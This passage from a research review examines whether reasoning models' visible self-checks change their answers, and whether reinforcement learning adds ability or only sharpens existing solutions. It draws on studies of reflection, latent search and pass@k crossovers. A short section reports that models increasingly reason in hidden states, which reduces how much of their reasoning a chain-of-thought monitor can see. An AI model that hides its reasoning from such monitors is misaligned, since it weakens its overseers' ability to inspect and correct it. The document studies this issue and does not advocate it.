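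The three heads are only part of the mechanism, because other small groups of heads had the same effect. The researchers found similar components in the base model before any reinforcement learning, which agrees with Gandhi's finding that Qwen already checked its work to some extent. They also found similar components in a larger model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

A proof or a recalled fact has no stated target for these heads to attend to, so a model would need another mechanism to judge it.

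### Search and correction without text

Some models can revise an answer before they write anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly. Huginn's final layers can turn the state after any pass into probabilities for the next token, so they could track its most probable answer over 30 passes.

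On 260 multiple-choice questions, the model usually spread its probability over several options before favouring one. When asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish", then "echinoderm". In 32% of cases it held one answer for at least three passes and then settled on another. Of these switches, 72% were away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% were to the correct answer. When the wrong options were plausible, the model kept changing its probabilities for 54% more passes than when they were obviously unrelated.

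Cui and Ye call this backtracking and report that accuracy was 34% higher in the cases that showed it. But these cases may have involved different questions from the rest, so the comparison doesn't establish that changing the answer caused the improvement. A model can also change its answer without testing and rejecting the first one, because its estimate can move from one option to another as it improves with more computation.

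Larger models are also becoming better at reasoning without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes improve it further. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with text prediction. One such architectural change may already be in use, since draganover cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly, as Huginn does. Such designs relax the limit on how far a model can reason in one step of computation, which Hashim (2026) describes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*.

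If models do more of their checking before they write a token, counting written checks will increasingly underestimate how much they check. But better answers without a written chain of thought are weak evidence of hidden checks, because a model can also improve by making better first guesses. Telling these apart would take experiments like Lee's, in which researchers disable a suspected check and see whether the model starts accepting wrong answers.

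## Whether the checking changes the answer

The strongest objection to the idea that checking raises accuracy is to its third premise, that the model's checks decide which answer it submits. Researchers who read long chains of thought find that most of the visible checks confirm a result the model already had.

### Reflection after the first candidate answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model wrote 3,427 chains. A separate language model then marked every line in each chain that stated a candidate answer. Everything after the first such line counted as reflection. People reviewed 426 of the marked answers and agreed with the marking in 94% of cases.

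Most chains stated several candidate answers. More than 90% of the moves from one candidate to the next were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or the same wrong answer came back. For most models, fewer than 2% of the moves turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the five tests, the final answer was only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate, although reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the first candidate and the final answer for four of the models.

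| Model | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | MATH-500 | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 → 52.1 | 59.0 → 64.3 | 85.2 → 90.8 | 61.5 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 → 82.1 | 72.7 → 80.3 | 92.2 → 97.4 | 81.2 → 84.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 73.5 | 90.9 → 93.9 | 79.3 → 82.4 |
| R1 (updated) | 89.6 → 90.0 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 89.1 → 90.6 |

The 90% figure is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems, because a model that is usually right at first has little to correct. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first candidate was wrong in 7.8% of chains, and an average chain stated almost seven candidates, so it moved from one candidate to the next about six times. Even if the model had repaired every wrong answer, corrections would have made up only 1.3% of those moves. Reflection lowered the error rate from 7.8% to 2.6%, removing two thirds of the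 errors. The change in accuracy is the better measure, and reflection raised accuracy a fair amount on MATH-500 and almost not at all on the 2024 AIME.

Even these gains may be slightly overstated. If the labelling model mistakes an intermediate result for a candidate answer, the first try looks wrong and the later reasoning appears to fix it. Reviewers disagreed with about 6% of its labels, which is enough to matter when the gains are only a few points.

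*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found even less benefit in the double-check that R1 and QwQ-32B often add once they have an answer. R1's double-checks corrected five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ's corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. Most of the checks only repeated the earlier reasoning.

In the study, R1 seldom found the cause of an error before trying again, but it did so on one geometry problem. The problem gave a quadrilateral an area of 288, while the coordinates R1 was using gave the whole surrounding triangle an area of 81. R1 detected the mismatch, traced the coordinates to code for drawing the figure, which used a different scale, and started over without them.

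### Training on chains with more reflection

Reflection changes few answers, yet training on chains full of it works well. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct chains from Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each chain, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers, and had Qwen3-8B write a final answer from each cut. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models, one from Llama and one from Qwen, on each of the six sets. Every set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest chains covered about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

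Models trained on the longest chains scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3, even though the models spent about 5,600 more tokens on reflection per answer. When the training chains came from R1, better first candidates accounted for 2.65 of the 3.8 points gained. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model learns other ways to solve a problem from the later passes through it, which helps it get new problems right sooner.

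However, these chains could hardly have taught the models to repair mistakes. The chains cut at the first candidate also ended in right answers, so the longer ones mostly confirmed an answer that was already right. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 6,000 problems for which they had both a chain with a correction and a chain with only confirmations. Varying the share of chains with corrections from none to all made no clear difference. After a wrong candidate, the next one was right only 4% to 6% of the time.

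Whether a model learns to correct itself may depend on whose mistakes its training chains contain. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training models on chains with planted errors followed by corrections. The models learned to correct planted errors reliably but not their own. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports more success with critiques the model wrote itself. The method kept the successful critiques for fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to reward useful reflection. Accuracy and self-correction improved, although models with about 1.5 billion parameters gained little.

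Ordinary RLVR seems to improve mainly the first candidate answer. Kang and colleagues tested two open models before and after this training. In the smaller model, first candidates became 7.7 points more accurate, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the larger model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

### What a revision can gain

Reviewing an answer can help or harm, and Yang and colleagues give a simple rule for the balance. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the initial answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it loses. Then

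$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

Suppose a model first answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and revision repairs a fraction $r$ = 10% of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $d$ = 1% of its right ones. It gains 2 answers and loses 0.8, so accuracy rises by 1.2 points. With the same $r$ and $d$ but an initial accuracy of 95%, accuracy would fall by about half a point. Revision helps only when the initial accuracy $p$ is below $r/(r+d)$, about 91% here. For a given $r$, a model with a higher initial accuracy therefore needs a lower $d$ for revision to help.

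To repair a wrong answer, the model has to reject it and then find the right one. If a check catches 95% of wrong answers but the next attempt succeeds one time in ten, the repair rate $r$ is only 0.095. A low repair rate can therefore mean that the check is poor or that the model can't do any better on that problem.

Results from prompted self-critique broadly fit the rule. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), models reflected on their answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of a model's sampled answers were wrong, but often did harm when half or more were right. On hard questions, it did harm only when all the sampled answers were right.

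Yang and colleagues had two recent low-cost models critique and revise their own work. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 points in mathematics and fell by 0.5 points in programming. Revision improved only two mathematics answers, one of which had been empty. On tasks in simulated apps, where the model reviewed its progress after every two steps, accuracy fell by 7.2 points. An agent can't always undo an action in an app, so a bad review may do more lasting damage there than in a chain of thought.

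### Does reflection matter more on hard problems?

A small average gain over five tests could hide large gains on hard problems, because the average includes many problems that the models find easy. Under the revision rule, the same $r$ and $d$ that add 1.2 points at an initial accuracy of 80% would add 6.7 points at 30%.

In Kang's results, the gains from reflection were smallest on the 2024 AIME, ranging from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1, and largest on Olympiad Bench, ranging from 3.4 to 8.6. On MATH-500, the easiest set, reflection removed a net 29% to 67% of first errors, depending on the model. On the harder 2024 AIME, where the models had more errors to repair, it removed at most 9%. This is what one would expect if reflection mainly catches slips, and errors on hard problems come from ideas the model does not have.

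### Checks before the first candidate answer

Kang's "first try" is the first candidate answer the model states, which may come long after its first guess. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before it stated a candidate answer and about 3,700 afterwards. If it tried a substitution, found a contradiction and switched to another method during those first 10,700 tokens, that work counts towards the accuracy of the first candidate. Kang found that models rarely change an answer once they have stated it, but they may still have dropped many conjectures before then.

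*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the first candidate can be from a first guess. When R1 had to answer AIME problems without any reasoning, 64 times each, the majority vote was right on 3.3% of them, compared with 76.7% when it reasoned normally. Much of the difference must come from working the problem out step by step, so the experiment does not measure what the checks contribute. But the difference is large enough that checks made before the first candidate could also contribute substantially.

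Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked for checks throughout the reasoning chain. They had GPT-5 separate "rechecks", which verify an earlier result, from "rethinks", which change the approach. Across four sets of mathematics problems, 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result, so checks that only confirm are not limited to the end of the chain.

Rechecks can improve accuracy even if few of them catch an error. If 5% do, a chain with 20 rechecks contains one correction on average, and a single uncorrected error can make the answer wrong. The true share is also uncertain. When Long and colleagues collected 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems for a later experiment, GPT-5 judged about 30% of them necessary, meaning that they had found or corrected an error. These figures exclude rethinks, in which a model gives up a failing plan.

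*FoE* (2026) reports that reflection is less frequent, less complete and shallower in later solutions than in the first complete solution in a chain. Reflection removed few errors in either the first solution or the later ones, but the paper recommends encouraging it within the first, where it is stronger.

### Confirming an answer in order to stop

A check that passes can be useful without changing the answer. When a model tries conjectures until one passes, the last check always confirms a conjecture, which is why the model stops. Counting how many checks pass therefore can't show whether the checks were needed.

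But one or two confirmations should be enough for this purpose, and it would make sense to check harder problems more. Mistral's Magistral Small produced over nine candidate answers per chain on MATH-500 and fewer than four on the harder 2024 AIME. The other models in Kang's study mostly showed the same tendency, though less strongly.

Dang and colleagues found one reason models keep checking for so long. They compared each final answer with the guesses the model made when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning chains were at least 21% longer in the half of cases where the guesses were further from the final answer, even though the models took about as long to reach their first answer in both halves. The models seemed to keep checking a reasoned answer because it conflicted with their immediate guesses.

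To test whether the hunch caused the extra checking, the researchers changed the hunch by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on false statements about letter-counting questions for which its hunches had been good. Its reasoning chains grew from 356 to 455 tokens, compared with a control group trained on unrelated false statements. Training on true statements where its hunches had been bad shortened the chains from 601 to 412 tokens.

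In another experiment, researchers deleted the question from the model's context as soon as the model reached an answer. The reasoning that followed became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by about half a point on the letter-counting questions. It rose on harder tests, largely because the model got stuck repeating text less often. Much of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary, both for correcting the answer and for deciding when to stop.

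### Removing checks

Comparing the first candidate with the final answer does not show what the model would have answered without the reflection, because the model was free to finish its chains. Kang and colleagues tested this directly by training a small model to detect candidate answers and using it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. The table compares the two measures, in percentage points.

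| Test | Gain from first candidate to final answer | Loss when reasoning stops at the first detected candidate |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| AMC | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The two comparisons nearly agree on average but differ on individual tests. On the AIME, stopping early lowered accuracy much more than the first comparison would suggest. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real candidate, which would exaggerate the loss. On Olympiad Bench, stopping early lowered accuracy by less than half of the apparent gain, perhaps because the model improved some first candidates when it wrote out its final answer. The experiment is evidence that reflection after the first candidate raises accuracy by a few points, but it can't establish whether the benefit is larger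 on hard problems.

Long and colleagues removed checks from the middle of the chain. Whenever a classifier detected the start of a recheck, a program inserted a sentence saying the result needed no further checking. This lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers, and shortened the chains by 11% to 13%. The checks therefore improved accuracy, but only slightly. Their full effect may be larger, since the program left rethinks alone and the models sometimes began another check despite the inserted sentence.

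The researchers then suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar rechecks in their collection had been unnecessary. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two of the models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, and the reasoning chains were still 8% to 9% shorter. Checking thus seems to help only in a minority of cases, which a program can partly predict.

A cruder test is to ban the words a model uses when it doubts its work. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that stops a model from writing "wait", "check", "verify" and similar words, along with common ones such as "but" and "now". *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when a model writes "wait" where it was unlikely to, the reflection that follows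 tends to merely affirm a result. Suppressing "wait" in these cases shortened answers without lowering performance.

Models can improve greatly without writing expressions of doubt such as "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that did not habitually write the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the 18, "wait" still appeared less than once in 20,000 tokens, and phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format, since one base model scored only 10.8% with its prompt template. The models may also have compared results with their targets without writing that they were doing so, which the experiments on hidden states suggest is possible.

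Deleting individual steps can make them look less important than they are. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), removing or altering a single step hardly ever mattered, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. If two checks would each catch the same error, the answer would change only if both were deleted.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) avoids part of this problem by replacing a sentence and having the model continue from there, so the rest of the chain can change too. Sentences that planned or dealt with uncertainty affected the final answer more than sentences that calculated. So some expressions of doubt do affect the answer, even if most checks do not.

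A model can also learn to leave out redundant steps. The training method in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) estimates each step's importance by intervening on it, then reinforces redundant steps less. Responses became up to 62% shorter, and average accuracy rose by up to 8.4 points.

### Adding checks

Correlation can also make reconsideration look harmful. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million reasoning chains from small models for changes of strategy. They found them in only 6.3% of chains, which were usually less accurate than the rest. But a model is more likely to change its strategy when the first one is going badly, so the comparison does not show that the change caused the errors.

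Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro triggered reconsideration themselves where the model had been uncertain. They ran the model a second time with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". The model's own changes of strategy did not reliably help, even when it was uncertain, so it seems to have been able to benefit from a second look but not to start a useful one reliably.

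When a model checks its answer and tries again, the second attempt may succeed by luck. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions for a psychological test, critique the failures and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Yet in 81% of the failures they classified, the model repeated the same kind of mistake, and the researchers attribute the improvement largely to chance. These steps were separate calls to the model, so the result may not apply to checks within a single chain of thought.

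*Reflective Confidence* (2025) compares reflection with a second try. When the model's confidence dropped in the middle of a chain of reasoning, a program either asked it to reflect or went back one sentence and let it continue from there. After reflection, 65.8% of the interrupted chains ended in the right answer, compared with 35.4% after the restart. Reflection therefore did more than give the model another try, although going back only one sentence would not have removed an error made earlier.

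Prompting a model to reflect more carefully can repair many wrong answers that its usual double-check misses. Chen and colleagues took 62 chains in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each one off after that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models then reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases. Because all the original answers were wrong, the experiment measures $r$, the share of wrong answers repaired, but not $d$, the share of right answers spoiled. For a model whose first answers are right 87% of the time, a prompt with this repair rate would lower overall accuracy if it spoiled more than about 10% of the right answers.

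Prompting a model to check its work can lower its accuracy. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), adding "Wait, let me verify each step" after Llama 3.1 8B's chain of thought lowered its score on a set of logic problems from 87.5% to 65%. The same addition raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 0% to 40%. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score well above zero, so the model's first pass probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Each score is based on only 40 problems.

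Kou and colleagues gave a model two copies of the same correct steps, planted an arithmetic error in one, and recorded whether the model expressed doubt within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the open model OLMo-3 was better at telling the faulty copies from the correct ones, but it also expressed doubt more readily, including about correct steps.

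## Whether training adds ability or moves pass@k into pass@1

RLVR seems to raise accuracy mainly by improving a model's first candidate answer. It might teach the model solutions it could not have produced before, or it might only raise the frequency of solutions the model already found occasionally, an effect researchers call sharpening.

Comparing the pass@k of the base and trained models can test whether training adds ability. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and the trained model solves it in 60%. The base model has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so the trained model has almost no advantage at pass@100. If training only makes the base model's existing solutions more likely, the base model's pass@k should catch up as $k$ grows on every problem the trained model can solve. If training adds ability, the trained model should keep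 a lead on problems that the base model practically never solves.

### Base models that catch up

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported an early sign of sharpening. The paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against its group and which DeepSeek later used for R1. On GSM8K and MATH, reinforcement learning raised the majority-vote accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model but not its pass@k. The paper concludes that training made right answers more common among the model's samples without improving its underlying abilities. It adds that this might not hold in general, because all the training questions came from data on which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the model.

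Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. They used six sets of mathematics problems and values of $k$ up to 1,024.

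At $k = 1$ the trained models were ahead, but the base models overtook them on every set as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. The number of samples at which this happens is the crossover. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. Two other trained models with high AIME scores, Oat-Zero and DAPO, began with leads of up to nearly 30 points and also lost them. The pattern was similar in mathematics problems with pictures and in programming, where guessing a correct answer is almost impossible.

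Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that one model almost always solved and the number that it never solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes the base model's good solutions more frequent, but adds no new ones and loses some.

They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens in a text. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's more typical answers. But this comparison covered only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over all tokens. An answer that mostly restates the question and works through routine algebra will have low perplexity even if the one step that matters was very unlikely.

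Training can also raise pass@k at every $k$, as it did by a wide margin when DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on R1's answers. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that a stronger teacher model can pass on solutions that a model would not find by itself.

The training fell far short of moving all of the base model's pass@k into pass@1. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

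### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model whose answers vary a lot will get some right by luck, and pass@k counts those answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct.

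They compared DAPO with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data. The two models were closer on easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva was too unlike DAPO's training problems, which were all in mathematics and had whole-number answers.

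These results depend on the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters that read each chain several times. If the judge tends to reject sound but untidy reasoning, it will penalise the base model more. The researchers examined cases where the judge had rejected every chain that led to a right answer, and agreed that the errors it found were serious.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by reading chains of thought by hand. They chose GSM8K questions that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model therefore didn't benefit more from lucky guesses than the trained model in these samples, but six AIME problems are too few to rule out the effect that Wen and colleagues found with a different model.

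Programming provides better evidence against pure sharpening because it doesn't require judging the reasoning. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from a model already fine-tuned on R1's answers. On most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, AceReason had a higher pass@k than its starting model up to $k = 1{,}024$. Since Yue and colleagues found crossovers in programming with other models, the outcome seems to depend on the model and how it was trained.

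### Longer training

The 2025 ProRL study argued that the models that lost their lead may have been trained too briefly or too narrowly. Its developers trained a small model for much longer on a wide range of tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, the study found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged losses in pass@k.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, describes such training. NVIDIA started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Long runs tend to stall because the model's attempts become too alike. NVIDIA sampled at a temperature of 1.2 to keep the attempts varied, and skipped problems that the model always or never solved, since it learns nothing from them. Training uses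 a reference copy of the model to limit drift, and NVIDIA periodically replaced this copy with a recent version so that the model could move further from where it began.

After about 16,000 GPU hours of training, average pass@1 had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Pass@1 measures only single-attempt accuracy, so even the larger gain doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or could already have solved the same puzzles with more attempts before training.

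Setlur and colleagues argued that their training method, e3, does more than move pass@k into pass@1, because it also raised pass@32 on two mathematics contests. But the original model could still overtake the trained one at $k = 50$ or $200$.

### What a crossover means for long tasks

Even a real crossover may matter little in practice when a task has many steps. In the earlier example, a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time. Suppose training makes it right on 99.9% of steps and unable to get the other 0.1% right in any number of attempts.

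On a single step, the base model overtakes the trained model's first-attempt accuracy at $k = 10$, because at least one of ten attempts with a 50% chance each succeeds slightly more than 99.9% of the time. On the whole task, the trained model succeeds 98% of the time at the first attempt, and the base model needs about four million attempts to match it. Training has only made each step more reliable, but sampling from the base model could not have produced the same result in practice.

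The model could not learn this through RLVR on the 20-step task directly, because almost no attempt would earn a reward. It would have to practise on shorter problems first. Greater reliability also can't solve a task that includes a step the model never gets right, so if training only makes individual steps more reliable, progress on long tasks must eventually stop too.

### o3 against o1-ioi

Readers discussing the sharpening result online soon brought up OpenAI's scores on the 2024 informatics olympiad. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that the o1-based system o1-ioi needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach 362 points, while o3, trained with much more reinforcement learning, scored 396 with 50. If reinforcement learning reduces what a model can reach with many attempts, it seemed odd that a model trained with more of it could score higher with far fewer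 submissions.

Others replied that the sharpening claim is about how a trained model compares with its own base model. o3 may have started from a better base model than o1, and OpenAI reported in its paper that the version of o3 it tested on the olympiad had newer training data. A better base model could explain the higher score even if reinforcement learning had narrowed both models' coverage.

The sharpening thesis also implies that o1-ioi gained less from its 10,000 submissions than its base model would have. If the base model could have solved the same problems in a few hundred submissions, it is less remarkable that o3 beat o1-ioi's score with 50. Some readers doubted that OpenAI would have published a score for 10,000 submissions if it knew that the base model did much better, but that is a guess about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI has not published the base models' scores, which would settle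 the matter.

OpenAI selected the 50 submissions for each problem from 1,024 solutions sampled from o3, taking those on which the model had spent the most computation. This rule is much simpler than o1-ioi's selection procedure because o3 did some of the checking in its own chain of thought. For problems whose solutions are hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple program, ran it alongside its fast one and compared the outputs. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can move checking into the chain of thought, regardless of what the base model could do with more samples.

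### When a crossover is only noise

Both sides had treated the crossing curves as an established fact. In September 2026, Yang asked whether the crossings were statistically real.

At large $k$, a few problems determine which curve is higher. On a test of 1,000 problems, a one-point lead amounts to ten problems that one model happened to solve at least once and the other did not. Estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ also come from the same samples. If the base model gets lucky on several hard problems, its curve will be too high over a wide range of $k$, so the width of that range adds almost no evidence that the base model is better. Error bars drawn separately at each $k$ don't account for this.

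Yang therefore analysed the difference between the two models on the same problems:

$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k_{\text{trained}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{base}}$$

Yang repeatedly reweighted the problems at random to estimate a band that should contain the whole true curve of $D(k)$ with 95% probability. A crossover counts as supported only if the entire band is above zero at some smaller $k$ and below zero at some larger $k$.

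Tests of nine public models, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, found little evidence of crossovers. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models as evidence. On a set of 1,000 problems, all four visibly lost their lead between $k = 25$ and $k = 74$, but only one met the criterion, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it no longer did after correcting for the number of models tested.

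This doesn't show that the other crossovers were false. With 1,000 problems and 256 samples each, Yang's test would detect a loss of the size estimated for ProRL only about a fifth of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 8,000 problems. More samples per problem would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems are chosen.

### How token limits change the result

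Base models often write longer or less organized chains of thought than trained ones, so a token limit cuts off more of their answers. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
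| About 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible at $k = 27$, not supported |
| About 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported |

The low limit hid the crossover by putting the base model at a disadvantage. It also exaggerated DeepScaleR's lead in pass@1, which fell from 19.1 points at the lowest limit to 7.6 at the highest.

In programming, a very low limit had the opposite effect. A limit of 2,000 tokens cut off half of the base model's answers but 61% to 82% of the answers from DeepScaleR and ProRL. Both trained models scored below the base model at every $k$ up to 64, although they had scored above it at $k = 1$ with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

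Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and tested four trained models with the highest limit and 128 samples per problem.

| Trained model | Parameters | Pass@1, base → trained | Trained model's lead at $k = 128$ | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 60% → 68% | −2.0 points | Yes, between 11 and 61 |
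| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 60% → 72% | −2.1 points | Yes, between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 74% → 80% | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 74% → 78% | −0.1 points | No |

ProRL fell behind its base model despite training for much longer than most such models, which is evidence against the idea that longer and more varied training is enough to prevent a crossover. AceReason stayed ahead of its base model, as it did in the programming tests by Wen and colleagues. The larger models may have avoided a crossover because of their size, but their training also differed, and four models are too few to separate the effects of size and training.

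### Two problems with the same starting rate

Two problems from the 2024 AIME show how a model can improve greatly at pass@1 and still lose coverage. ProRL's base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts (11%). After training, the model solved one problem in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Chance can't explain the difference. Yang split the trained model's attempts at each problem into two halves. The model solved the first problem in 53 of 64 attempts in one half and 52 of 64 in the other, and it never solved the second problem.

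On these two problems, average pass@1 rose from 11% to 41%, while pass@128, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts, fell from 100% to 50%. If pass@1 had risen to 41% on both, pass@128 would have stayed at practically 100%. A crossover can therefore appear even when hard problems become easier on average, if the model improves on some and no longer solves others.

In all 20 datasets that Yang examined, problems with the same success rate before training differed afterward by much more than chance would explain. This contradicts many accounts of sharpening, in which a problem's success rate after training depends only on its rate before, with easy problems improving and the hardest getting worse.

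DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 of the 1,060 problems (about 3%), meaning that the base model solved them at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never did. DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that its base model never solved, and ProRL solved 11, so their net losses were 21 and 22. In other comparisons, including some without a supported crossover, the share of lost problems was often about 2%.

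Removing the 33 lost problems turns the deficit at $k = 128$ into a lead, but this is true almost by definition. A more useful control removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results, and the crossovers remained. Some of the 33 lost problems may also have been lost by chance, since a problem with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 128 would yield no right answer in 128 attempts 37% of the time.

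The wrong answers suggest that many of the losses are real. Over 99% of the trained models' attempts at the lost problems ended with a complete answer, so the token limit did not cause these failures. The most common wrong answer to a lost problem made up 51% to 58% of the attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. For about half of the lost problems, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

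The model had trouble moving away from that answer even with help. For nine problems that ProRL had persistently failed, Yang gave it the start of a correct solution from the base model and let it continue. It never reached the right answer when given up to 128 tokens of the solution. It succeeded 2% of the time with 2,048 tokens and 17% with 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution in most cases.

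In one problem, a trained model found that some corner regions overlapped, which was the observation it needed to reach the correct answer, 179/250. It then wrote "Wait, perhaps another way", abandoned the correction and returned to the naive answer, 89/125, which it gave in 125 of 128 attempts.

### Why training loses some solvable problems

A model can have the same success rate on two problems but distribute its wrong answers differently. A simple form of sharpening is to square each answer's probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 11% and 89 wrong answers have 1% each. After squaring and rescaling, the right answer rises to 58%. If one wrong answer instead has 60% and 29 others have 1% each, the right answer falls to 3%.

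In real training, the reward for right answers works against such losses on the training problems. Test problems get no reward, so training may only make the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often. Yang derived a more general version of this effect for reinforcement learning that penalises drift from the base model. In separate experiments with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO reduced the average number of different answers in 256 attempts at a problem from 18.2 to about 4.

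*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) offers another explanation, which is that the right answers may never appear during training and so can't be reinforced. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer 92% of the time, and that group gives GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model's answers less varied, so the rare right answer can disappear before training makes it more common.

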